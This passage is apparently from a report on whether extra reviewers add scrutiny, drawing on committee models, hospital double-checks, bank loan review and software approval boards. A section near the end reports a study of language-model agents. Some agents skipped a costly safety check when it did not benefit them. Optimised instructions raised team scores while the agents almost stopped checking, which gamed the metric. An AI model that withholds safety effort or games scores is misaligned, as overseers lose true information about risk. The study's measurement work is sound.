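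Persico compared rules that approve a project when the votes for it exceed some number. The best of these rules also makes the best use of the information members have gathered. Gerardi and Yariv (2008), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, allowed other kinds of rule and found that the best one generally does not make full use of the evidence members have gathered, because the prospect of a worse decision gives them a stronger reason to look for evidence.

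Li (2001), in *A Theory of Conservatism*, had already identified a simple rule that encourages committee members to gather evidence. Suppose a committee leans towards approval, because most proposals are good or because it mainly fears missing a good one. Its members know it will probably approve a project whatever they find, so further evidence is worth little to them. If the committee commits itself to a somewhat higher bar than the evidence justifies, it will refuse a weakly supported project even when that project is probably good. Members who want good projects approved then have more reason to gather the evidence needed for approval.

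The gain in effort can be large compared with the loss from a distorted bar. In one version of Li and Suen's model, good projects score 1 on average and bad ones score 0, with random error in the evidence. Suppose the error in the combined evidence has a standard deviation of 1, and wrongful approvals matter a quarter as much as wrongful rejections, after allowing for how common bad projects are. The best bar for given evidence is then −0.89. Raising it to −0.5 increases the expected loss from errors by only 3 per cent, but makes a little extra evidence more than twice as valuable to each member. If the bar kept rising, extra evidence would eventually become less valuable.

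The standard should be distorted more in larger groups, because their members free-ride more. Li and Suen suggest that this may help explain why criminal trials, which usually have larger juries than civil trials, also require stronger proof. But a stricter standard helps only when the committee is inclined to approve. In the running example, the reviewers lean towards refusal because an unread proposal is not worth launching. By Li's argument, the standard should then be slightly lower than the evidence justifies, so that a careless review carries a real risk of launching a bad project.

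These papers all assume that reviewers must find the evidence themselves, but in project approval the proposer usually supplies most of it. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) adds a lobbyist who wants a policy enacted whether it is good or bad. The lobbyist first chooses a test of the policy, which takes him no effort, and must publish the result. Committee members can then put effort into investigating privately before they vote simultaneously. Akkar proved that no voting rule does better than letting the most demanding member decide alone. Any other rule is at least as likely to block a good policy and to enact a bad one, and takes the members at least as much effort.

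The most demanding member is the one who would require the most certainty before approving if she decided alone. The lobbyist knows that she will investigate if he provides too little evidence, so he provides enough that she doesn't need to. He also wants every good policy to pass. Suppose half of all policies are good and she will approve without investigating once she is 90 per cent sure. The lobbyist's best test then clears every good policy and about 11 per cent of the bad ones, so she is exactly 90 per cent sure that a policy that clears it is good. If she requires 95 per cent certainty, the test still clears every good policy but only about 5 per cent of the bad ones. Adding voters cannot raise the standard above hers, because a member who might be outvoted has less reason to investigate than one who decides alone.

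This is the strongest theoretical case for a single accountable reviewer, but it depends on the proposer being unable to hide a bad result. A research team comes close to meeting this condition if it must publish the outcome of a pilot run, whatever it is, but not if it can run ten pilots and report the best one. Akkar also leaves out sequential voting, so his proof does not rule out a sequence of reviewers that performs as well or better.

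When a committee has to find its own evidence, disagreement among its members can be useful. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, found that, for a given voting rule, a more polarised committee gathers more information. The best committee in his model requires unanimity. One moderately biased member effectively makes the decision, while the others, all strongly biased in the opposite direction, serve as sources of information.

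### When several reviewers do add scrutiny

In the model, adding a second reviewer reduces the effort of both because they look for the same flaws, neither can see what the other has done, and the first loses nothing when the second catches her mistake. Changing any of these assumptions can make a second reviewer worth having, though letting reviewers see each other's work does so only under certain conditions.

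A second reviewer need not dilute effort if the two check different things. Suppose half of the bad projects have faulty code and the other half have a faulty research case. An engineer checks only the code and a scientist only the research. Neither can rely on the other, because a flaw that one misses will certainly pass. If each check takes half as much work as a full review, both choose the same *e* as a lone generalist would. Specialists should also be quicker at their own part. If a generalist's *k* is 0.4 and specialists can do the same check with half the work, each specialist detects 80 per cent of the flaws in her own area. Then 20 per cent of bad projects pass, compared with 60 per cent for one generalist and 51 per cent for two.

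Separate tasks also make it easier to see who failed. Rauh (2018) notes in *The O ring theory* that an employer who can monitor each person's effort or output will always discover and punish those who shirk. When a run fails because of faulty code, the signature on the code review shows that the engineer missed the fault.

When both reviewers look for the same flaws, letting the second see how hard the first has worked can make the problem worse. The first can do little, knowing that the second will see this and have to do more. In the model in which both examine every project, the first reviewer does nothing once *k* reaches 0.5, and the second works as hard as a lone reviewer would. At *k* = 0.8, this reduces the share of bad projects that pass from 31 to 20 per cent, but only because one person is again doing all the work. At *k* = 0.4, visibility raises the share from 51 to 57 per cent.

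Visibility works better when the tasks depend on each other. Suppose a project succeeds only if both its code and its data are sound. Each is sound with probability 0.5 if nobody checks it, and 0.9 if somebody checks and repairs it. The effort of a check is equivalent to a loss of 3, and each reviewer loses 10 if the project fails. If the first reviewer has done her check, the second raises the chance of success from 45 to 81 per cent by doing his, which is worth 3.6 to him. If she has not, he can raise it only from 25 to 45 per cent, which is worth 2, so he does not check.

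When neither reviewer can see the other's work, both may skip their checks, each correctly expecting the other to do the same. When the second reviewer can see the first's work, she knows that if she skips her check he will skip his too, and the chance of success will be 25 per cent instead of 81. This makes her check worth 5.6 to her, so she does it. She would do it even with only 5.4 at stake, but the second reviewer needs at least 8.3 at stake, because nobody's work depends on his. The last reviewer in the sequence therefore needs the greatest personal stake.

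Colleagues who work together repeatedly can also hold one another to putting in effort. In a review of research on group incentives, Glover notes that rewarding such a group for its joint performance can motivate its members to monitor one another.

Showing a reviewer her colleagues' *verdicts* is different from showing her their work. In *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information* (2025), Shen studied a client who consults experts one at a time and hires one of them to carry out the advice. To get the most effort from them, the client should tell each expert nothing about who came before and stop as soon as further advice could not change the choice. Each expert consulted then thinks it likely that few others have been asked and that good advice will win the job. Shen notes that Gershkov and Szentes reached a similar conclusion for voters, who should be asked in turn without being told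 their place in the order or what the others found.

**Undiluted personal stakes.** Effort is still diluted when each reviewer stands to lose the full *L*, because the first loses nothing if the second catches her mistake. If she instead answers for every bad project she passes, including those the second reviewer stops, her effort returns to *k*. The second reviewer adds about *k*(1 − *k*) when bad projects are rare. The pair now does better than a lone reviewer at every value of *k*, and at *k* = 0.8, 17 per cent of bad projects pass. If both examine every project independently and each answers for all their own misses, each works as hard as a lone reviewer would, and only 4 per cent pass. This requires the organisation to record each verdict separately and to find out which projects were really bad.

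A second reviewer can also strengthen the first one's incentives by checking her work instead of repeating it. *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) models a government agency in which an official under a chain of overseers chooses how hard to work. The first overseer can make the effort to investigate, then decides whether to keep or fire the official. The second can also investigate, and decides whether to keep or fire the first overseer. Voters at the top see only the overseers' decisions and whether the policy succeeded.

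One overseer has limited power to make the official work harder. Adding a second can make it more credible that the first will reward hard work and punish shirking, because her own job now depends on judging the official correctly. Under some conditions, the official then works harder than he would with no overseers. Further overseers can also help, but only while the highest one is uncertain enough about the result to find an investigation worthwhile. If the overseers learn whether the policy succeeded before they decide whether to investigate, none of them investigates. They keep their subordinates after a success and fire them after a failure, which the voters could have done without any overseers.

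## What second checks have done in hospitals, banks, software teams and AI agents

Theory alone cannot show whether a second review adds more scrutiny than it removes, because that depends on how much each reviewer slackens. Hospitals offer the most data. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it, and researchers can compare each dose with the prescription. Even there, few studies measure the nurses' effort. Most count the errors nurses catch or the errors that remain after the check, and very few follow what happened to the patient.

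### Two nurses and one dose

Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched the literature up to October 2018 and found 13 studies that measured how often nurses double-checked, whether they made fewer errors when they did, or both. They rated three of the studies as good, and two of those three tested whether double-checking reduced errors. One found significantly fewer errors with double-checking and the other did not. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

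The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses over 46 weeks on three Australian wards for elderly patients, each with a different schedule of single and double checking. Nurses made 2.98 recorded errors per thousand doses when they checked alone and 2.12 when they checked in pairs. However, the researchers counted errors from charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss many mistakes, and the error rate fell on all three wards during the study.

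Another trial randomised five hospital units and followed 5,238 insulin injections. Double-checking seemed to reduce the odds of an error by 28 per cent. Once the researchers allowed for the same nurses giving many of the injections, the reduction shrank to 15 per cent, which could be due to chance. The comparison also favoured double-checking, because nurses in that group reported their own errors, while researchers searched the other group's medical records for errors.

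*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) avoided these recording problems by using a simulated patient and planting errors. The trial assigned 43 pairs of nurses either to a drug that required a double check or to one that did not. In the double-checking group, 33 per cent caught a wrong dose and all caught a wrong drug, compared with 9 per cent and 54 per cent in the single-checking group. But the double-checking group handled insulin and the single-checking group handled midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the policy. With so few pairs, the difference in dose errors could also be due to chance.

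In the good-quality study that did find a significant effect, researchers observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital. Nurses double-checked 81 per cent of them, and the odds of an error were 56 per cent lower for those doses. The researchers did not assign the checks at random, so the double-checked doses may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Supporters of double-checking also cite high detection rates. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a 2001 study in which independent checks caught 95 per cent of errors planted in medication carts and pharmacy orders. A single careful check might have caught most of the same errors, so this figure alone does not show what the second check added.

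A second checker may also sign without having checked every step. In one British study in the review by Koyama and colleagues, nurses followed the double-checking rules at least 90 per cent of the time for 11 of the 15 steps in giving a dose, but only 30 per cent of the time when calculating the dose. A second person would have to do real work at that step, and a second answer would be most informative there.

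### Checks that are not independent

In an independent double check, each nurse verifies the medicine without knowing what the other has concluded. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, perhaps by naming the drug and dose and asking her to confirm them. The second nurse is then more likely to see what she expects.

Westbrook argues in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026) that hospitals should stop requiring double checks for most medicines. She bases much of her case on two studies by her own group. In the first, observers followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these. Nurses carried out 36 independent checks and 3,296 primed ones, and skipped or did not finish the other 231.

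The primed checks made no measurable difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they double-checked and 71 when they did not. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors in timing. According to Koyama and colleagues, only 1 to 4 per cent of such errors cause actual harm.

For the remaining 1,577 doses, the policy let the nurse decide whether to ask for a second check. Nurses asked for one on 416 doses and made 29 errors per 100 on those, compared with 37 per 100 on the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the nurse's experience, interruptions and other circumstances. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a check, so they may have asked when they were unsure, which is when a colleague is most useful. But nurses who asked may also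 have been more careful with those doses in ways the observers did not record.

The study could not show whether independent checks work, because nurses so rarely checked independently. Westbrook's group therefore ran a randomised simulation that enforced independence. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs in two-hour sessions, sometimes checking alone and sometimes double-checking. They had 640 opportunities to catch a planted error.

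| Nurses | Errors caught alone | Errors caught by independent double-checking |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Double-checking helped overall, but less than expected. If two nurses each caught 66.3 per cent of errors and their mistakes were unrelated, they would together catch 89 per cent. Either the nurses worked less hard in pairs or they tended to miss the same errors.

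The trial provides some evidence of social loafing, the psychologists' term for the tendency to put less effort into a task that others share. Less experienced nurses caught 26 per cent more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. Westbrook puts the drop for nurses in general at 10 per cent. This drop is in what the first nurse catches, so it is compatible with the finding that two nurses together catch more errors than one alone.

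The less experienced nurses were more thorough than the experienced ones when working alone, and they gained nothing from a partner. The effort-dilution model in the previous section predicts a difference in this direction. With *k* set to each group's solo detection rate, the model predicts a pair detection rate of 67 per cent for the less experienced nurses, which matches the trial. For the experienced nurses it predicts 62 per cent, but they caught 82.5 per cent. The match for the less experienced nurses may well be luck, and the model does not account for whatever made the experienced nurses good partners.

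Planted errors were also much more common than serious mistakes are on a real ward, which may have kept everyone alert. Nurses told the researchers that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

### What happens when hospitals drop the second check

A children's intensive care unit in the United States tested replacing double checks of high-risk medicines with single checks. The study covered 37,968 doses given to 4,417 patients over 40 months. The researchers found no significant change in reported medication errors, length of stay or deaths. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.94 minutes for a single check.

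Mortality and length of stay are final outcomes, which most of the other studies did not measure, but they are insensitive measures. A child's survival in intensive care depends on many things, so the effect of a change in a few rare medication errors would be hard to detect. Reported errors are closer to what the check is meant to prevent, but they depend on staff noticing a mistake and choosing to report it.

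*Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, a retrospective audit of public and private hospitals, found more favourable evidence for double-checking. The errors it examined had lower odds of possibly or probably harming a patient if they involved a double check. Such an audit starts from errors that staff have already found, so it cannot show how many errors double-checking prevented, or whether hospitals used double-checking for different kinds of medicine.

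Hospitals may also be asking for checks that nurses cannot carry out. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse, and because they believed the check was unnecessary. In some studies, reminders, training and barcode systems that record each check improved compliance. In England, Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) describes a feasibility study of removing unnecessary double checks.

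### Two people and a bribe

Organisations also require a second signature to guard against dishonesty, a rule called the four-eyes principle. Two officials should be harder to bribe than one, and each might be ashamed to take money in front of the other. But Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, notes several corruption cases in which people bribed a whole group of decision-makers.

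Economists study corruption with bribery games, in which one player can offer money to another, who can return the favour at other participants' expense. The two players run some risk that the experimenter will detect and punish them. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that adding the four-eyes principle to a standard game of this kind increased corrupt behaviour.

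*Do two bribe less than one* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) reports a later experiment in which two people on the briber's side had to agree. This requirement had no effect when participants played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The result does not contradict the first experiment, which applied the principle to a different role.

These games measure whether people knowingly do wrong, such as by taking a bribe, and not how carefully they read. A reviewer who skims a proposal may sincerely hope that it is sound. The experiments are still relevant to project approval when both reviewers stand to gain from a launch, because a second signature adds little protection if the second reviewer wants the same wrong decision as the first.

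### A second reviewer who wants something else

In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) studied a large European bank that gave its two reviewers opposing incentives. His data cover 76,372 home loan applications between February 2008 and September 2011. A loan officer entered each applicant's details, and a computer used them to calculate a credit rating and the size of the loan relative to the value of the property. The officer could approve safer loans alone, but riskier ones also needed a risk manager's approval. The bank paid loan officers by the volume of loans they made. It paid risk managers a fixed salary and held them responsible if too many borrowers defaulted.

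The loans that risk managers approved defaulted slightly more often than the rest, at 3.18 against 2.81 per cent, but they were riskier to begin with. To separate the effect of the review from the risk of the loan, Berg used a rule change in May 2009, when the bank began to require a risk manager's approval for several more categories of loan. In those categories, the odds of default within two years fell by about 59 per cent relative to categories where the rule had not changed.

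He also compared loans on either side of the new threshold. Among loans for 90 to 100 per cent of the property's value, those with a rating of 5 needed only the officer's approval, and 4.36 per cent defaulted. Those with a rating of 6 were slightly worse risks on paper and also needed a risk manager's approval, but only 2.54 per cent defaulted. There was no such drop between the two ratings before the rule changed. Officers could sometimes avoid the second review by altering what they entered. Berg had a record of their first entries, and the effect was only a little smaller when he used those.

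The default rate fell, which means that the risk managers could distinguish good loans from bad ones, or that officers sent them better applications, or both. Refusing loans at random would have reduced lending without changing the default rate among the remaining loans. Berg describes a case in which a risk manager refused a loan for an old house because nobody had allowed for the cost of repairs. The officer had good reason to overlook this cost, because they would have earned credit for the loan.

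Reducing defaults is worthwhile only if the bank does not turn away too many good borrowers. Risk managers approved about 80 per cent of the applications they saw. If refusing the other 20 per cent halved the default rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the refused applicants would have had a default rate of 15 per cent over two years, which is also Berg's estimate. If the bank lost about 31 per cent of each defaulted loan, as it expected to on loans of this kind, lending to those applicants would have cost roughly 2.3 per cent of the amount lent each year, compared with a profit margin of about 1 per cent. If risk managers had instead caused a third of applicants to go without a loan, as another of Berg's figures suggests, that third would have had a default rate of 10 per cent and an annual loss of about 1.6 per cent. Refusal would still have been better on average, though some of the people refused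 would have repaid.

Berg attributes the improvement to incentives. The effect was about the same whether the loan officer had handled many applications or few, so the risk managers did not seem to be making up for inexperience. In slides for a talk in Chicago, Berg compares them to the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against candidates for sainthood. The official knew no more than anyone else but had different incentives, and his presence alone discouraged weak candidacies. If risk managers worked the same way, the second review made the first reviewer more careful.

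The data do not show how much of the effect came from better applications. Some research that Berg cites suggests the reverse, including experiments by Falk and Kosfeld in which people performed worse when they saw monitoring as an attempt to control them. DeYoung (2014), in *Session on “Risk Management”*, accepted that the results were large and robust, but said that fully understanding them would require learning more about what caused them.

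Berg's comparison also leaves out a single reviewer who answers for losses, the arrangement that matters most for a choice between one reviewer and several. When the bank relied on one person, that person earned more by approving loans and took little blame for defaults. The study shows that adding a sceptic to such a reviewer can greatly improve decisions, but not that the pair would do better than a single accountable reviewer.

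### Approval boards for software changes

Software companies decide many times a week whether to release a change to a running service. In some companies, a colleague on the same team reviews the code and the team releases it. In others, the team also needs permission from a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes for the whole organisation.

DORA, a research programme that surveys software professionals, found in its 2019 report *Accelerate State of DevOps* that respondents who needed outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA also looked for evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes and found none.

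Part of the first result follows from how DORA measures performance, which includes how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to reach users. A team that waits for a weekly board meeting will do worse on both, even if the board makes good decisions. The share of changes that fail is a better test of whether the board catches errors.

But even an accurate survey of failure rates would not show how many failures the boards prevent. Suppose that 20 per cent of changes to old, fragile systems fail without outside approval, that a board reduces this to 10 per cent, and that 10 per cent of changes to modern systems fail without a board. If companies set up boards only for their fragile systems, a survey will show the same failure rate with and without a board, even though the boards halve the rate on the systems they review. A run of failures may also lead a company to create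 a board. Since the same person describes both the approval process and the team's performance, someone frustrated with the process may describe both too harshly.

*Medical error in neonatal units* reports a survey of 89 Italian hospital units for newborns. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year as units that double-checked every drug. Yet units that double-checked nothing did not differ significantly from those that double-checked everything. If more checking simply reduced errors, the units without any checks should have had the highest odds. The units with selective checks may have introduced them in response to errors, or may have been better at noticing and reporting errors.

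A software company could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning some medium-risk changes to outside approval and comparing how often changes fail with and without it. If that is impractical, the company could require approval above a fixed risk score and compare changes just above and just below that score, as Berg did with loans.

### Language-model agents that can keep their effort for themselves

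In all of these studies, researchers had to infer effort from errors. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured it directly in AI agents, using a text game based on Holmström's analysis of teams. Each agent must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which, and to do so it must pay for the information and give up the chance to earn a reward on a task of its own. It can then post an anonymous warning.

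In the simplest version, a script played the other agent, so that the team succeeded if the tested agent paid for the information and failed if it did not. Team success was worth 1 in total, of which the tested agent received a share *α*. Its own task was worth 0.35, and the information cost *k*. Paying was therefore in the agent's own interest only if

*α* > 0.35 + *k*.

For example, an agent that received half of the team's reward and paid a cost of 0.20 would lose 0.05, although the team as a whole would gain 0.45.

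Malenfant varied the share and the cost over 3,015 decisions for each of five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private interest almost exactly. It never bought the information when buying would leave it 0.05 worse off, bought it 69 per cent of the time when buying and not buying paid the same, and always bought it when buying would leave it 0.05 better off. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched just as sharply.

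By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 bought the information in 98 per cent of the decisions in which it would lose by doing so, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46 per cent, though both had correctly worked out which choice had the higher payoff. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. Not every model shirks when its effort is hidden, and some nurses similarly ask for a second check that no rule requires.

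This willingness did not carry over reliably to the full game, in which the models played both roles. Fable 5 bought the information 56 per cent of the time when it was free, apart from the lost chance to do its own task, and 6 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.15. None of its teams succeeded at any of the costs tested. Opus 4.8 always bought the information when it was free, but did so 13 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.40, and its teams' success rate fell from 93 per cent to zero. Malenfant ran only 45 games for each model at each cost, but the changes are large.

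The experiment also shows how good results can hide a lack of checking. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its teams' scores. Their success rate rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while the share of agents buying the information fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. In the games used to develop the new instructions, the unsafe option always looked the most valuable, and the instructions relied on that pattern. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent, and then to zero.

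Judged only by the original results, these agents would have looked like a very careful team. To fix the problem, Malenfant used a training method that replays the same visible case with different hidden facts and rewards an agent for how much its information improves the result. Agents trained this way kept buying the information when the pattern changed. An organisation could test human reviewers in a similar way by occasionally giving them a proposal with a planted flaw that has no familiar warning signs.

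The game tests whether an agent will make an effort that mainly benefits someone else, and the result depended on both the model and its share of the reward. It does not test whether a second check helps, because two agents never check the same decision.

### Independence, expertise and visible work

The table sorts the main comparisons between one reviewer and two by whether the second reviewer worked independently and how that reviewer differed from the first.

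| Setting | Independent of the first reviewer? | Difference from the first reviewer | Result of adding the second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required checks on hospital wards | Almost never | Usually none by design | No measurable reduction in errors |
| Simulation, less experienced nurses | Yes | None by design | No significant change in errors caught |
| Simulation, experienced nurses | Yes | None by design | 26% more errors caught, after adjustment |
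| Home loans | No, relied on the officer's file | Opposing incentives | Defaults fell by more than half |
| Software changes | Unknown | Outside the team | No evidence of fewer failures |

Independence seems to help when two people with the same job look for the same errors. Without it, the second nurse mostly repeated the first one's answer. The bank's risk managers were not independent in this sense, since they read the officer's documents, spoke to the officer and never met the borrower. But they had a reason to look for problems that the officer preferred to ignore. A second reviewer with different aims may therefore be worth having even if he sees the first one's work. If he has the same aims, he should probably form an opinion first.

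There is less evidence on expertise. Double-checking helped experienced nurses but not less experienced ones, but the trial did not pair nurses with specialists who knew about different kinds of error. Berg compared experienced and inexperienced loan officers without measuring what the risk managers knew. In theory, a second reviewer is most likely to help when each reviewer checks a different part of the project, but neither study tests this.

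The studies of human reviewers also didn't vary how visible each person's work was. The bank came closest, because everyone knew that risk managers would take the blame for defaults. A simulation like the one with nurses could test the effect of visibility directly. In half of the sessions, the researchers would tell the first nurse that they would record every error she missed, including those her colleague caught later. If she then caught as many errors as she did when checking alone, hospitals could keep the second check without making the first nurse less careful.

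## What it costs to pay reviewers for careful work

The bank Berg studied paid its risk managers a fixed salary, which alone gave them no reason to read carefully, and relied on the threat of blame for defaults. An organisation that wants to pay for careful reading directly can base the pay only on what it observes, which in the running example is the reviewer's verdicts and the results of the projects he approves.

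The calculations below are an illustration based on that example, not a published result. The reviewer is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about his average pay, and his pay cannot fall below zero. He reads a proposal either carefully or not at all. Careful reading costs him κ, the money value of his time and effort.

### Why a bonus for success is not enough

Suppose the organisation pays a bonus *s* whenever an approved project succeeds, and nothing otherwise. A careful reviewer earns the bonus on 45 per cent of proposals, because half are good and he approves 90 per cent of those. If he approves everything unread, he earns it on 50 per cent and saves the effort κ, so he is better off by 0.05*s* + κ. A larger bonus widens this gap.

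A share of the profits has the same defect if the reviewer does not also share the losses. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) examines this problem for an agent who decides whether to experiment with a new feature. A fixed share of gains and losses leads him to experiment exactly when it is worthwhile overall, provided his losses are not capped. A cap protects him after a very harmful launch, so his interests diverge from the organisation's. The cap would do no damage if harmful features were never launched by mistake.

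The careful reviewer in the running example still approves one bad project in five. To make reading worthwhile for him through profit-sharing alone, the organisation would have to pay him at least 6.67κ for each success and take 20κ from him for each failure.

### Paying for rejections as well

The organisation can instead add a payment *r* for each rejection. It pays nothing for a failure, the least that limited liability allows. The table shows the reviewer's average pay per proposal, minus the cost of his effort.

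| What the reviewer does | Average pay less effort |
|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 0.45*s* + 0.45*r* − κ |
| Approves everything unread | 0.5*s* |
| Rejects everything unread | *r* |

Careful reading has to pay at least as well as either alternative, and the lowest payments that achieve this give all three the same payoff. The second and third rows are equal when *r* is half of *s*. The first row is then 0.675*s* − κ, which equals 0.5*s* when *s* is κ/0.175. The organisation therefore pays about 5.71κ for a success and 2.86κ for a rejection.

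A careful reviewer receives 3.86κ on average and spends κ, so his rent is 2.86κ. The rent equals the rejection payment because he could always earn that much by rejecting everything. If a careful reading costs him $10,000, he gets about $57,100 for each success and $28,600 for each rejection, or $38,600 per proposal on average.

Once the reviewer has read a proposal, he also has good reason to report what he found. After a favourable reading, the project has an 82 per cent chance of being good, so approval is worth 4.68κ to him and rejection 2.86κ. After an unfavourable reading, the chance is 11 per cent and approval is worth only 0.63κ.

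Gromb and Martimort (2007), in *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise*, derived the same kind of contract for an expert whose two types of error are equally likely. With the approval rates used here, the rent is

κ / [(1 − *a*)(*p*1 − *p*2)],

where *a* is the share of good projects among those the reviewer sees. The rent is larger when careful reading is less accurate, because the result then says less about whether he read. It also grows with the share of good projects, because an unread approval is then more often right.

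A fine would remove this rent, as it would for a worker on a bonus. The organisation would pay the reviewer 2.86κ for a success, pay nothing for a rejection, and charge 2.86κ for a failure. Whitmeyer and Zhang (*Buying Opinions*, 2022) showed more generally that an organisation can get the best possible outcome from a risk-neutral expert if it can impose large enough penalties.

### How easily the balance tips

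At the least-cost payments, the reviewer is indifferent between reading and not reading, so a small change in his beliefs can stop him. If he thinks that 60 per cent of proposals are good instead of 50, he does better to approve everything, and at 40 per cent he does better to reject everything. To keep him reading across this range, the organisation has to pay about 7.96κ for a success and 3.89κ for a rejection. When half of the proposals are in fact good, this raises his average pay from 3.86κ to 5.33κ.

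A reviewer's concern for his reputation can also upset the balance. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) points out that, because only failures go on record, an adviser who does not want to look incompetent will decline some projects that the organisation would want approved, even if he shares all of its aims. In the running example, a reviewer who receives the least-cost payments and also fears for his reputation will reject everything unread. If he dislikes a failure as much as losing κ, the organisation can correct this by paying κ less for both successes and rejections, because the harm to his reputation then serves as part of the missing fine.

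The example also leaves out partial effort, such as skimming. A contract that makes a reviewer prefer careful reading to no reading may still make them prefer skimming to both.

### Why the second reviewer's rent is higher

Suppose the laboratory adds a second reviewer, who sees only what a careful first reviewer has passed. Of every 11 projects that reach him, 9 are good. If he approves everything unread, 82 per cent of the projects succeed. If he reads carefully, 74 per cent of the projects he receives are approved and succeed, and he rejects 23 per cent.

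The same steps give his pay. He is indifferent between approving everything and rejecting everything when *r* is 9/11 of *s*, and reading carefully is worth as much to him as either when *s* is about 9.60κ and *r* is about 7.86κ. His rent is 7.86κ for each project he reviews, nearly three times the first reviewer's, although both do equally hard work equally well.

The reviewer's rent is so high because approving everything is now nearly right. To discourage the reviewer from doing that, the organisation has to pay almost as much for a rejection as for a success. But a generous payment for rejection gives the reviewer a reason to reject everything, so the organisation has to raise the payment for success too.

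The first reviewer's rent does not change. Her colleague will turn down a tenth of the good projects she approves, so her payment for a success has to rise from 5.71κ to 6.35κ, but she receives it less often.

These rents change the earlier calculation of when another review is worth its cost. The next table shows the highest κ, at a million dollars per unit, for which each reviewer adds more than the organisation pays, first when it can observe effort and pay only for that, and then when it must also pay the rent.

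| Reviewer in the sequence | Rent per project reviewed | Highest κ, effort observed | Highest κ, effort hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.86κ | $150,000 | $39,000 |
| Second | 7.86κ | $355,000 | $40,000 |
| Third | 30.4κ | $18,000 | $560 |

Hidden effort removes most of the second reviewer's advantage, but hiring him is still about as easy to justify as hiring the first. He earns more per review, but he reads only 55 per cent of the proposals and prevents more losses. A third reviewer is hardly ever worth paying, because 95 per cent of the projects that reach him are good.

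### Finding out about rejected projects

Much of this expense arises because the organisation doesn't see how rejected projects would have turned out. Investors sometimes do find out. *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (2025), a model of private investing, assumes that the investor eventually observes the return on a company it passed over, perhaps because a competitor funds the company or a later financing round reveals its value. The investor can then make an adviser's pay depend on whether a recommendation to pass was right.

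In the running example, the organisation could pay the first reviewer 2.86κ for each correct verdict and nothing for a mistake. A careful reviewer is right 85 per cent of the time, and one who approves or rejects everything is right half the time, so the rent falls to 1.43κ. The second reviewer's rent falls much further, from 7.86κ to 1.43κ, because the organisation can pay him a large reward for stopping one of the few bad projects without also paying him for the good ones he rejects unread.

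The organisation doesn't need to learn how every rejected project would have turned out. Gromb and Martimort show that if it finds out only some of the time, it can raise the payment enough to keep a risk-neutral expert's average pay the same. It could find out by launching a few rejected projects at random. The fewer it launches, the less it loses on them, but the larger the prizes must be. If the laboratory launched one rejected project in a hundred and κ was $10,000, the first reviewer would receive about $2.86 million whenever one of these failed. Few laboratories would offer such a prize, and even fewer would launch a project that has an 89 per cent chance of being bad to keep a promise to a reviewer.

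A more practical source of evidence is an early indicator, such as a small pilot whose result arrives after the reviewer has reported. In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, Xia (2025) describes a consultant who predicts whether a new product will be profitable over many years. The firm has to pay the consultant long before it knows, so it relies on early sales or customer satisfaction. Under limited liability, the cheapest contract pays the consultant only if the report and the early evidence agree. Xia found that even very noisy evidence can motivate an expert as long as it reveals something about every possible state, though the cost may be very high.

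Suppose the laboratory has an indicator that is right 70 per cent of the time and covers every proposal, whether or not the reviewer approves it. The table compares the rents.

| What the organisation observes | First reviewer's rent | Second reviewer's rent |
|---|---|---|
| True outcomes of approved projects only | 2.86κ | 7.86κ |
| True outcomes of all projects | 1.43κ | 1.43κ |
| A 70 per cent accurate indicator for all projects | 3.57κ | 5.61κ |

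It is cheaper for the laboratory to wait and base the first reviewer's pay on the true outcomes of approved projects, but to base the second reviewer's pay on a rough indicator that covers rejected projects. An organisation that can afford to collect evidence on only some rejected projects should therefore start with those the later reviewer rejected.

Xia also shows how to choose between indicators when there are two states and two possible results. In his example, one indicator is right 70 per cent of the time in either state, and the other gives a positive result for 50 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones. The first always makes it cheaper to motivate the expert, even though a positive result from the second is slightly stronger evidence that a project is good. The cost depends on how far apart the two results are as evidence, and the second indicator's negative result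 is only weak evidence that a project is bad.

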